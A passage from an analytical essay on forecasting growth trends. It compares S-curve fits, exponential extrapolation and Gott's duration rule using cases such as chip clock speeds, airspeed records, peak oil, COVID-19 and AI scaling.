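More readings narrowed the range when the software gave an answer, but the software still gave none in the cases where it had failed before. This was a harsh test, because the noise had a fixed size of 0.05, which was larger than the quantity being measured until about time −3. Software can also fail to converge even when the data contain some information. One reader repeated the exercise with a method that starts from broad assumptions about all three parameters, and so always returns some answer. With 10,000 readings from the early stretch, this method put the growth rate between 0.91 and 1.01 (the true value was 1), but the ceiling and the inflection date remained poorly determined.

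*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports the most optimistic result, from a study with Alain Debecker of some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. (Modis's 2007 article gives the confidence as 95%.) Cook's results were much worse at the same point on the curve, but Cook's noise was far larger in proportion to the early readings.

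Modis's rule is harder to apply to an unfinished trend, because a forecaster has to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half the range. The 2007 version refers to half of the *fitted* curve. But fits to early data tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level, and with such a fit the data always seem to cover half the range. The rule would then give an error of 20% for an estimate that might be too low by a factor of a hundred. It is reliable only when evidence other than the fit shows that the trend has passed its halfway point.

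Modis argues that a forecaster should have good reason to expect an S-curve, such as a well-defined population that multiplies and competes for a limited resource. The forecast then holds under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period covered by the data. For example, a competitor's powerful new product doesn't invalidate a sales forecast if competitors launched such products throughout that period. Modis also accepts a good fit to a large section of an S-curve as justification, but early data cover only a small section.

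### Which curve should be the default

Forecasters disagree about whether to include the end of exponential growth in a forecast when the data can't locate it.

One side argues that forecasts should include a point where growth levels off, because a pure exponential is certain to fail eventually and people who see only a rising curve may plan as if it will keep rising. Estimating that point forces the forecaster to ask which resource will run out and to commit to a guess that others can check. On this view, a rough guess with wide error bars is better than an exponential curve whose author can always say afterwards that nobody expected it to last forever.

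The other side answers that an S-curve adds a parameter, the ceiling, that early data cannot determine. Any estimate of it depends largely on noise and the choice of curve, so giving a figure suggests false precision. *Think before you fit* (2025), a review of such problems in biology, warns that weakly identifiable parameters can undermine predictions beyond the data used for fitting, which are the predictions a forecaster needs. A closer fit to past data doesn't solve this problem, because an exponential is a logistic curve with an infinite ceiling. A logistic curve fitted by the same criterion can therefore always match the exponential or do slightly better, even when the true growth is exponential. Ge and colleagues preferred a sigmoid for AI data partly because of its fit to past results, and it forecast a plateau in the near future.

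A growth model that never levels off can still be legitimate. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on how fast AI might improve itself, Ord (2026) treats the exponential as a close approximation to the early part of a longer curve. The true equation contains another term, for an effect such as overcrowding, that starts very small and later dominates. Ord accepts a model that holds only over a limited range, provided that it predicts better there than equally simple alternatives.

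That defence is sound but incomplete, because exponential growth differs from most approximations in that the growth itself carries the quantity out of the range where the model holds. A simple law for the stretching of a spring also fails beyond some point, but only if somebody pulls the spring that far. A quantity that grows exponentially gets there on its own, and sooner than intuition suggests. In the example, five years of doubling turn a 3% error into a twofold one.

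Extending the exponential and assuming a low ceiling are both unsafe defaults, and which one produces the larger error depends on how far growth is from its ceiling. Suppose that in year 5 one forecaster extends the exponential and another assumes a ceiling at twice the current level, as early fits tend to suggest. For year 10, the exponential gives 1,024, about twice the true value of 506, while the other forecast cannot exceed 62, about an eighth of the true value. If they make the same choices in year 10, the exponential gives about 16,000 for year 15, almost 17 times too high, while the low ceiling of about 1,012 is nearly perfect. Neither forecaster could have told from the early data which case they were in.

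In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI will level off before some worrying point. They should either present a model of what drives the growth or explain why they reject the duration rule, under which a trend of unknown cause lasts about as long again as it already has. That is a fair demand of someone who names a date for the plateau. It applies equally to someone who extends the exponential far into the future, since that forecast also assumes that the ceiling is higher than the values it projects.

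Sometimes the ceiling can be estimated without any help from the curve. A disease cannot infect more people than there are. If each case at first infects $R$ others, and people mix at random, the epidemic stops growing once a share

$$1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

of the population is immune, which is two thirds for $R = 3$. Armstrong suggests that a forecaster who knows the ceiling should first draw the pure exponential and then guess how far the real turning point will lag behind it, using whatever is known about the brake. For a logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling, the lag is one doubling time. In the example, the exponential reaches 500 just before year 9 and the logistic curve just before year 10.

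An error of a factor of two in the estimated ceiling moves the estimated date of the inflection point by only one doubling time. If a quantity doubles every seven months, a forecaster who knows the ceiling to within a factor of ten can place the inflection point within a window of about two years, provided that growth has been steady and slows along a logistic curve. If the plausible ceilings span ten orders of magnitude, the window is more than nineteen years wide.

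## How successive technologies can keep growth exponential

A forecaster who correctly predicts a technology's limit can still be wrong about the quantity it improves, because another technology may take over. In 1939 a German pilot set a world speed record of 755 km/h in a piston-engined aircraft. Such aircraft have since reached only 855 km/h in level flight, so a forecaster in 1939 would have been right to think that piston engines were near their limit. But by 1956 a jet had flown at 1,822 km/h.

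Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, used this pattern to explain progress in general. He argued that each method follows an S-curve, and that a new method takes over as the old one nears its limit, so the total keeps growing exponentially. He counted five methods of computing since 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

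### Steady arrivals

Suppose that three new technologies arrive six years apart, with none after them, and that each eventually multiplies performance by eight. The multiplier for each technology follows a sigmoid that starts at 1 (no effect), reaches 4.5 after three years and levels off at 8 after six.

| Year | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C | Performance (A × B × C) | Doubling every two years |
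|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 4.5 | 1 | 36 | 23 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 4.5 | 288 | 181 |
| 18 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 512 | 512 |
| 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 512 | 4,096 |

Up to year 18, performance returns to the exponential every six years, and in between it rises to at most about 1.6 times the exponential's value. On a logarithmic plot it looks like a staircase that follows a straight line, and more overlap between the technologies would smooth out the steps. By year 18 all three technologies have levelled off, but we can't tell from the performance figures up to then whether a fourth is coming.

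If each technology multiplies performance by $m$ and a new one arrives every $\Delta$ years, the doubling time is

$$T = \frac{\Delta}{\log_2 m},$$

which here is 6/3, or two years. If the interval stretched to nine years, or if each technology only quadrupled performance, the doubling time would rise to three years. Growth would still be exponential, but slower.

Multiplying the effects makes sense when improvements work together. Kurzweil's examples are CMOS circuits, better wiring and pipelining, each of which raises a computer's power by its own factor. When a new technology replaces the old one, researchers often add the sigmoids instead. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, use the sum

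$$T(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{K_i}{1 + e^{-r_i(t - \tau_i)}},$$

where $K_i$ is the ceiling of technology $i$, $r_i$ its initial growth rate and $\tau_i$ its inflection point. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) models AI development in a similar way. For a sum to grow exponentially, each ceiling has to be a fixed multiple of the one before. With ceilings of 8, 64 and 512, the newest technology ends up supplying 88% of the total.

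### A fixed number of components

Ge and colleagues prove what happens when the number of components is fixed. They multiply $k$ logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Here $x$ is time and $\alpha$ is the gap between inflection points, which must be at least 2. Each curve has a ceiling of 1.

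The result follows almost entirely from the logistic brake, under which each component's relative growth rate, $1 - \sigma$, falls from about 1 to about 0. When quantities multiply, their relative growth rates add, so

$$\frac{f'(x)}{f(x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[1 - \sigma(x - i\alpha)\right].$$

This sum is roughly the number of components that have not yet saturated. It starts at $k$, falls by one around each inflection point and ends at zero.

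If three components each double once a year at first and have their inflection points in years 10, 20 and 30, their product initially grows eightfold a year. It grows about fourfold a year between years 10 and 20, then about twofold a year until year 30, and stops growing soon afterwards.

The theorem puts bounds on each stage. Before the first inflection point, $f$ grows as $e^{kx}$. Between the first and the last, it is roughly

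$$f(x) \approx \exp\left[-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right],$$

whose growth rate, $k - x/\alpha$, falls steadily to zero. After the last inflection point, $f$ is already at a quarter of its ceiling or higher, so it has at most two doublings left. Ge and colleagues call the middle stage exponential growth with a shrinking base, but growth at a falling rate is slower than exponential. On a logarithmic plot the curve starts to bend at the first inflection point, long before the plateau.

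Why, then, did the three technologies in the table produce steady growth? Each of them had no effect until it arrived, so only one was growing at a time. In the theorem all $k$ components grow from the beginning and none arrives later. The formula that Ge and colleagues fit to AI data is closer to the table. It makes capability proportional to

$$\text{base} \times (1 + \gamma \times \text{reasoning}),$$

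where "base" stands for what a language model can do without reasoning, "reasoning" for the quality of its training to work through problems step by step, and $\gamma$ for how much reasoning contributes. OpenAI introduced the first model with such training, o1, in 2024. The 1 in the formula means that reasoning has no effect before it exists. The theorem leaves the 1 out for simplicity, and so leaves out the steady growth that new arrivals can produce. With or without it, growth ends when the last component saturates.

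Fixing $k$ therefore assumes that growth ends, so the theorem cannot be used to predict that end. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that extrapolating the exponential means predicting that breakthroughs will keep coming, which they consider reasonable given how common breakthroughs have been in the past decade, but not guaranteed. They leave it to people who know the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They also acknowledge that the multiplication still needs validating, and that researchers could split the two components further, for example into data, training methods and network architecture. That would change $k$ without changing anything about AI.

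### The long record of information technology

In computing, new technologies kept replacing old ones for more than a century. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) covers six data series: the density of information storage, the bandwidth of cables, the speed of computation, and the cost-effectiveness of each. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century. The storage data run from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, and the computation data run from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

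They rejected plain exponential growth in all six cases because the doubling times had shortened. Successors that arrived at ever shorter intervals or brought ever larger gains would produce this pattern. Kurzweil had found the same pattern in 49 calculators and computers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

Nagy and colleagues could not determine which kind of curve the faster growth followed. The candidates were a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date and so must stop fitting the data before then; a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially; and two exponentials joined at a break. The three curves lay close together over the period with data and diverged widely after it. The joined exponentials usually scored best, but Nagy and colleagues expected them to predict poorly,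 since a trend that has changed once may change again.

The series contain only record performances, so a technology that stalled drops out of the data once another has passed it. The underlying database also dates from 2006, too early to show much of what followed the end of Dennard scaling. For example, operations per joule have been doubling more slowly since about 2000, the opposite of the long-run pattern.

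Kurzweil later claimed more broadly, in *The Singularity Is Near*, that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), checked several aspects and got mixed results. Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, but clock frequency had stopped doing so in 2004. The capacity of DRAM chips, used for a computer's main memory, used to quadruple every three years. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. The price of SRAM had fallen more slowly since 1990. Hard drives got cheaper exponentially for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and were comparatively flat afterwards.

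Taken literally, then, the claim is false. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that Kurzweil knew about clock frequency and usually emphasizes price-performance, a measure on which the trend had held. Any technology that raises operations per dollar improves price-performance, so multicore chips and AI accelerators could continue the trend after clock speeds stalled. Clock frequency tracks only one method of speeding up computing, and no other method took over when it stalled. A broad measure is more likely to keep growing because more technologies can raise it.

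### Airspeed, where the successors stopped

Between 1906 and 1965 the official airspeed record rose from 41 to 3,332 km/h, doubling about every nine years as engineers switched from propellers to jets and improved both. In 1976 the US Air Force pilot Eldon Joersz raised it to 3,530 km/h in an SR-71 Blackbird, a gain of only 6% in eleven years. His flight is still the record for crewed jets.

Physics does limit how fast aircraft can fly, but growth in speed stopped with the SR-71, three doublings below that limit. At about 28,000 km/h, an object near the top of the atmosphere is in orbit, and an aircraft going faster would have to push itself downwards to stay in the air. At the old pace, aircraft would have reached that speed in the 1990s, so exponential growth could not have continued much beyond then.

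The SR-71's speed was close to the limit for its type of engine. Air heats up as a fast aircraft compresses it, and *40 Years Ago Today* (2016), a press release from the FAI, which certifies aviation records, gives an engine temperature approaching 427 °C during the record flight. Aircraft with other engines have flown faster. The X-15, a rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and the uncrewed X-43A, which takes in air as a jet does, reached 10,870 km/h in 2004 after a launch in mid-air. Engineers lack an engine that can power a takeoff from a runway and also work at such speeds. Trevithick (2026), in *High-Speed Aircraft Startup Hermeus Joins Forces With Northrop Grumman*, explains that ramjets and scramjets, the usual air-breathing engines for hypersonic flight, do not work properly below the speed of sound, and that a practical engine combining them with an ordinary jet turbine has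 long been sought.

There was also little money for a successor. The manufacturer built only 32 SR-71s. In 2022 the US Air Force awarded a contract for a hypersonic prototype under a programme called Mayhem. The programme had budget and other problems, and its status was unclear by 2024. Hermeus, a company founded in 2018, first flew a drone faster than sound in May 2026 and hopes to pass Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound) with the next version, compared with the SR-71's Mach 3.3.

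*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out the limit of the engines, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next type. Both predictions seem easier in hindsight. The technical and economic causes are also hard to separate, since nobody knows how soon the combined engine would have worked with heavy government funding. The distinction still matters to forecasters because a trend that stopped for lack of money can resume when somebody decides to pay.

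Chipmakers had a better reason to pay for new technologies than aircraft makers did, because the market for aircraft faster than the SR-71 never grew the way the chip market did. Computing companies try to move to a new technology as the old one nears its inflection point, a practice known as technology jumping. Until recently, each move brought in enough new customers to finance the next. Chipmakers needed those customers because factories kept getting more expensive; Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years. If the market stopped growing, new technologies could stop arriving even if they were still physically possible.

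### Naming the S-curves afterwards

The claim that growth continues as long as successor technologies arrive is hard to refute. If growth resumes after a pause, its defenders can point to a new S-curve, and if growth stops, they can say the last S-curve was the final one. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning about this, that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments".

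Burg and Ausubel's study of transistor density shows that the same history can be described with two successive technologies or with six. They took the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild and then from Intel, and compared three models using a score that is lower for a closer fit and higher for extra parameters. Two successive exponentials scored −26, two logistic curves −40 and six logistic curves −46, so the data favour S-curves over a plain Moore's law. In the six-curve model, density rises roughly tenfold or more in about six years and then barely changes for at least three.

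The six waves may also partly result from the method. The search procedure looked for steep stretches followed by flat ones, and with data from one manufacturer at a time, a flat stretch may only be a gap between product launches. Burg and Ausubel explained the waves after finding them, and for one they cite the 80486 processor of 1989, which seems to me more a product of denser transistors than a cause of them.

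A fair test of whether successive technologies keep growth exponential needs predictions made in advance, and Kurzweil made several in 2001. He predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, that three-dimensional circuits would take over, and that computing would keep growing exponentially. Growth did continue, but transistor counts kept doubling until at least 2021, and three-dimensional circuits were not the main technology that took over. AI chips now use stacked memory, but Dally attributes most of their gains to shorter number formats and matrix units.

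Kurzweil also predicted too fast a pace. He expected $1,000 to buy $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second by around 2023. An H100 cost $30,000 that year and performed about $10^{15}$ calculations per second, so $1,000 bought about $3 \times 10^{13}$, roughly nine doublings short of his prediction. Graphics cards for games were cheaper per operation, but not by enough to close the gap. Successor technologies kept arriving, but they did not sustain the acceleration Kurzweil had extrapolated.

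Airspeed is a counterexample to the claim that successive technologies always keep growth exponential. A version limited to one field could still be tested if its defenders chose the measure in advance and said how long a pause would count as failure. In the history that divides transistor density into six S-curves, the inflection points are six to eleven years apart, so fifteen years without growth in a broad measure such as operations per dollar would be strong evidence that the succession had ended, even if someone later named a new successor technology.

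Successors can also keep arriving while bringing ever smaller gains. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, notes that a large S-curve can consist of a cascade of smaller ones. Burg and Ausubel fitted one large S-curve through the inflection points of their six waves, and it levelled off after one or possibly two more waves. They call this a speculative leap, and with only six points, the curve's ceiling is as uncertain as that of any other early fit.

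## How three forecasting rules have fared on past trends

A forecaster who can't name the next technology, or say which limit will stop the present one, can still use a rule that needs little more than the trend's own history. One rule is to fit an S-curve and read off the ceiling. Another is to extend the straight line on a logarithmic plot. The third, the duration rule, gives the odds that a trend of a given age will end by some date, but doesn't predict what level it will reach. All three have a track record, though how good each one looks depends a lot on who chose the examples.

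### Fitting an S-curve

The total amount of oil a country has pumped must eventually level off, because the ground holds a finite amount. Yearly production is the slope of that total over time, so if the total follows a simple S-curve, production peaks at the curve's inflection point. M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, used this idea to predict when American oil production would peak.

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, noted that American oil output had doubled every 8.7 years from 1880 to 1930 and had grown more slowly since. He based his ceiling on geologists' estimates of how much oil was recoverable, not on that slowdown. They put the total at about 150 billion barrels, of which the country had already pumped a little over 50 billion. The area under a graph of yearly production has to equal the total, so he had little freedom in drawing the rest of the curve.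 It peaked at about 1965, and raising the ceiling by a third, to 200 billion barrels, moved the peak only to about 1970.

US oil production did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels. It then fell until 2008, to 1.8 billion, according to Deming's *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (2023). New technology then raised output quickly, and it passed the 1970 level in 2018. The US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) reports a record 13.7 million barrels a day for 2025, or 5 billion a year, and forecasts slightly more for 2026.

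Deming concludes that Hubbert was wrong and that his method never had any predictive validity, because Hubbert himself conceded that production could peak more than once. The 1956 paper contains a counterexample in Illinois, where production peaked a second time, much higher, after seismographs let geologists find oil hidden by glacial debris. Hubbert expected a third round of discovery there, yet he drew the national curve with a single peak.

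Still, Deming's verdict seems too harsh. Some fourteen years ahead, Hubbert predicted the date of the peak to within about five years, and he was right about the direction of output over the next four decades. His estimates of the amounts were much less accurate. By 2000, American output was 2.3 times what his curve implied, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*. By 2021, the country had pumped 239 billion barrels in total, well above the higher of his two ceilings.

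Hubbert's forecast for the world did worse. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and a peak in about 2000. Estimates of the total were already unstable when he wrote. A few years earlier the geologist L. G. Weeks had put the Middle East's share at 155 billion barrels, and Hubbert raised it to 375 billion. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* puts the peak on his curve at 34 million barrels a day. In 1969 he allowed for a total of as much as 2,100 billion barrels, which gave a peak of 103 million a day, again in 2000. Figures in Rigzone's *Who Is the World's Biggest Oil Producer?* imply that the world produced about 101 million barrels a day in 2025, including liquids other than crude oil, and demand was still growing.

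Later forecasters kept moving the date. A group of geologists expected world oil production to peak in 2000 or 2003, and one of them, Kenneth Deffeyes, chose Thanksgiving Day 2005. Sorrell and Speirs note in *Hubbert's legacy* that forecasts of an imminent peak often rely on fitting curves to past discoveries or production. Sandberg and colleagues point out that these forecasters had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a ceiling, but still failed fairly consistently.

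Hubbert's success with the American peak is therefore weak evidence for curve-fitting, since he took the ceiling from geology. A good fit after the event doesn't add much evidence either. In *Testing Hubbert*, Brandt (2006) compared bell-shaped curves with other simple shapes on production records from 139 regions, but stressed that this did not test the model's predictive ability. Production can also follow a bell curve for reasons other than depletion. Deming cites Pennsylvania's anthracite coal, whose output followed such a curve but fell because people stopped wanting it, with plenty left in the ground.

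Epidemics test forecasts faster, because the outcome is known within months. In July 2020 Wang, Zheng and colleagues used a logistic model to forecast that COVID-19 would peak in late October and infect 14.12 million people worldwide. Sandberg and colleagues report that the count had reached at least ten times that number by September 2021. In the spring of 2020, Tátrai and Várallyay had proposed trusting a fit only once cases had passed a third of its ceiling. But their own ceilings were far too low, so anyone following the rule would have trusted forecasts that were wrong. Logistic fits to the Chinese outbreak worked well, but researchers made them in retrospect.

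Some of these misses had causes that no curve could have captured, such as second and third waves. Forecasts can also change an epidemic's course if governments act on them, but that would make the forecasts look too pessimistic, and the COVID-19 curves were mostly too optimistic.

The low ceilings are partly a product of the fitting itself, because early data hardly constrain the ceiling. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, measured the bias in forecasts of how many people will adopt a new product. They studied the Bass model, in which the number of adopters $N$ grows as

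$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \left(p + q\,\frac{N}{L}\right)(L - N).$$

Here $L$ is the eventual number of adopters, $p$ the rate at which people adopt on their own initiative and $q$ the strength of imitation. With $p = 0$ this is the logistic curve.

In published studies, the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters at the last observation. Van den Bulte and Lilien refitted the Bass model to twelve real innovations as more data came in. The estimated ceiling rose by roughly 5% for each 10% rise in the number of adopters. At that rate, it would rise by about 40% as the number of adopters doubled. They then simulated products that followed the Bass model exactly and found about the same drift, so a wrong model can't be the whole explanation. Under conditions typical of marketing, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low and the imitation effect 30% too high. Making the model more flexible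 caused the estimates to shift more.

An error of 20% is small compared with the errors in the COVID-19 forecasts. Marketing data often cover much of the S-curve, and the bias is larger when the last observation is further below the true ceiling.

Official forecasters have also been accused of expecting growth to level off too soon, though not necessarily because they fitted an S-curve. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares solar power's actual growth with the projections in successive editions of the International Energy Agency's yearly report, the *World Energy Outlook*. The agency repeatedly projected that new installations would level off or even fall, but they kept growing at about the same rate. The agency describes its projections as scenarios that follow from stated policies, so, like the chip industry's roadmaps, they are only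 partly forecasts.

Solar has still not levelled off. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that solar generation grew 30% in 2025 and reached 8.7% of the world's electricity. Hoekstra's chart shows yearly installations, and generation would keep rising for a while even if those stayed flat. If solar generation keeps growing 30% a year and total electricity generation 3%, solar would supply half the world's electricity in about seven and a half years and all of it in about ten and a half. Solar's growth has to slow by then, unless electricity demand grows much faster.

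Birth rates are a similar case, but the trend is downward. Alexander shows a series of United Nations projections for countries where the birth rate was falling. Each projection showed the decline slowing soon after the forecast, but the actual rate kept falling steadily. Alexander adds that South Korea's rate may have stopped falling in 2025, while Colombia's and Chile's were still falling. A birth rate can't fall below zero, so the demographers were right that the decline must slow at some point, but they had no good way to tell when.

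### Extending the straight line

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested the simplest alternative. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For each past year, they used only the data up to that year to forecast the cost in every following year, up to twenty years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check against actual costs.

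Each forecast starts from the latest cost and assumes that it will keep changing at its recent average rate. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, the forecast for $\tau$ years later is

$$\hat{y}_{t+\tau} = y_t + \hat{\mu}\,\tau, \qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of past yearly changes in the average. The rate depends only on the first and last points of that stretch. For most of the tests $m$ was just 5, so the forecaster looked at six years of data and extended them by up to twenty.

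Farmer and Lafond assume that the cost follows a random walk, in which each year's surprise shifts all later costs. A forecaster who fits a line through all the points assumes instead that costs return to the line after a bad year. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the near future. It also leads to a formula for the size of the errors. In its simplest version, the expected squared error is

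$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

times the variance of the yearly surprises. The $\tau$ comes from surprises that pile up after the forecast. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from having misjudged the rate of improvement, a mistake that the forecaster repeats every year. Taking square roots gives the typical error, in multiples of a typical yearly surprise.

| Years ahead | Error with 5 past changes | Error with 16 past changes |
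|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because good years and bad years each tend to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the predicted growth of the errors matched the data well at nearly every horizon.

Their example is the price of solar modules, which had fallen about 10% a year since 1980. They used 33 years of price changes to forecast that the price would keep falling about 10% a year from its 2013 level of $0.82 per watt. Their formula gives about $0.15 in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of 2.8 in either direction. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Error bars this wide make the forecast much more modest than a straight line alone.

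Several of the technologies had clear breaks in their trends. Farmer and Lafond did not model these, so the breaks add to the measured errors. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless, but the method gives no warning of a particular break. At horizons beyond eleven years, where the tests cover fewer technologies, there was also some evidence that progress was slower than forecast, as one would expect if some trends bend.

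The choice of technologies probably makes the straight line look better than it is. To decide which ones counted as improving, Farmer and Lafond used each complete record, including years that lay in the future for most of the forecasts. A technology that got cheaper for ten years and dearer for the next ten could fail their test, even though a forecaster halfway through would have extended its trend. Nuclear power, whose costs rose, is among the thirteen they dropped. (Not all thirteen are broken trends. Crude oil and American maize are also on the list, and may have had no trend to break.)

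Clock frequency would have been an extreme outlier by this method. It grew 31% a year from 1971 to 2002, and extending that trend to 2024 gives about 1,100 gigahertz, some 180 times the actual record. If its yearly surprises were about as large as those in transistor prices, the typical error 22 years ahead would be a factor of about seven, and the chance of so large a shortfall would be less than 1%. This rough calculation suggests that error bars from ordinary technologies are too narrow for one about to reach a physical limit.

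Forecasting costs from cumulative production instead of time doesn't help much. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this rule with time-based forecasts and finds that in the vast majority of cases their errors had the same sign and a similar size. A forecaster therefore learns little from seeing the two agree.

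### The duration rule

Neither the straight line nor its error bars show how long the trend will last. In May 2026 Alexander proposed that people who distrust detailed models of AI progress default to what he calls Lindy's law. Under "true ignorance", they should expect a process to continue for about as long as it already has. He illustrates this with two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and another that erupted ten minutes ago. A passer-by who knows nothing else would expect only the second to erupt within the hour.

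The odds follow from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the life of the trend. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend of age $t$ will end within the next $s$ years if its total life is shorter than $t + s$, which means that the share already passed is greater than $t/(t+s)$. The chance of this is

$$1 - \frac{t}{t+s} = \frac{s}{t+s}.$$

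Alexander dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The rule then gives a 2/9 chance, or 22%, that the trend ends within two years, and even odds that it lasts at least seven more. The 90% interval for its remaining life runs from about four months to 133 years. Seven years is the median remaining life, not the average as Alexander's wording suggests, because the formula gives an infinite average.

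The start date matters a lot. Alexander also mentions 2017 as a possible start, and someone else might count from September 2024, when the first reasoning model came out.

| Trend counted from | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Even odds of ending by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| September 2024 | 1.7 years | 55% | early 2028 |

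Alexander's wording gives some support to the last row. He applies the rule to the time until a trend "changes shape", counted from the last such change. If reasoning models made progress faster, the trend changed shape in 2024, and its age starts from there. But this counts speeding up as a change of shape, so the 55% covers a further acceleration as well as a slowdown and isn't the probability of a plateau.

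Clock frequency had been growing for about thirty years when its growth ended in 2004. At that point, the duration rule gave the growth a 1-in-31 chance (about 3%) of ending within a year and even odds of lasting until 2034.

One such case can't refute the rule. If the rule is right, about one in every thirty-one trends of that age should end within a year, and this report discusses clock frequency because it was one that did. The result also depends on the trend's age when the rule is applied. When the trend was one year old, the rule would have given it only a 1-in-30 chance of lasting to thirty. The case does count against the rule when compared with a rival forecast from the time. An engineer who in 2004 put the chance of a break within the year at 50% would have assigned about sixteen times as much probability to what happened. A real test would take many trends, chosen without regard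 to how they turned out, and check whether those of a given age ended as often as the rule predicts.

The rule predates its use in AI. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published it in 1993, after using it successfully on the Berlin Wall. Caves, in the first of two papers titled *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, quotes Gott's account of telling a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Gott then applied the rule to Stonehenge, Broadway plays, the journal *Nature* and the human species.

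Carlton Caves, a physicist, thinks that the usual argument for the rule is wrong. It's true that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives. But this holds for something picked at random whose age is unknown. Once the age is known, as Caves (2008), in the second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains, the odds depend on how long things of that kind tend to last. If $\Pi(t)$ is the chance that such a thing lasts at least $t$ years, the chance that it survives another $s$ is

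$$\frac{\Pi(t+s)}{\Pi(t)}.$$

This equals $t/(t+s)$ for every age, as the duration rule requires, only if $\Pi(t)$ is proportional to $1/t$. Half of the trends that reach any given age must then go on to reach twice that age. For example, half of those that reach one year must reach two, and half of those must reach four.

Gott's rule gives a dog an even chance of living to twice its current age, which is too high for an old dog. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered Gott a bet on each of the six that were over ten. Gott would win $2,000 if the dog lived to twice its age and lose $1,000 if it didn't, so by his own rule he could expect to win $3,000 overall. He declined, on the grounds that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and none had reached twice its 1999 age.

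Caves still calls the rule the "best bet" when nothing is known about how long such things last. Clock frequency didn't meet that condition, because the growth of power density already implied a time scale much shorter than thirty years. Alexander would probably agree, since he offers the rule only as a fallback and thinks understanding the process is better. For AI, then, the rule is worth using to the extent that nobody can estimate how long the money, chips and ideas behind the trend will last.

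The duration rule is easy to confuse with the tendency of early S-curve fits to put the ceiling at twice the current level. The rule doubles the time a trend has lasted, while the fits double the level it has reached, and for an exponential these give very different forecasts. For clock frequency in 2002, doubling the time would have meant another twelve doublings in frequency, while doubling the level meant one, which is about what happened. The low ceiling was right in 2002, but a forecaster who always put it at twice the current level would have been wrong in 1975, 1985 and 1995.

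### Who chose the cases

Alexander's list, which he calls a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", is not a random sample. Sandberg and colleagues also chose oil and COVID-19 to show S-curves failing. Someone with the opposite aim could compile an equally embarrassing list of people who expected progress to continue, starting with the chip roadmap's forecast of 20 gigahertz by 2012. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The error was almost the opposite for solar, where official projections were too pessimistic for years.

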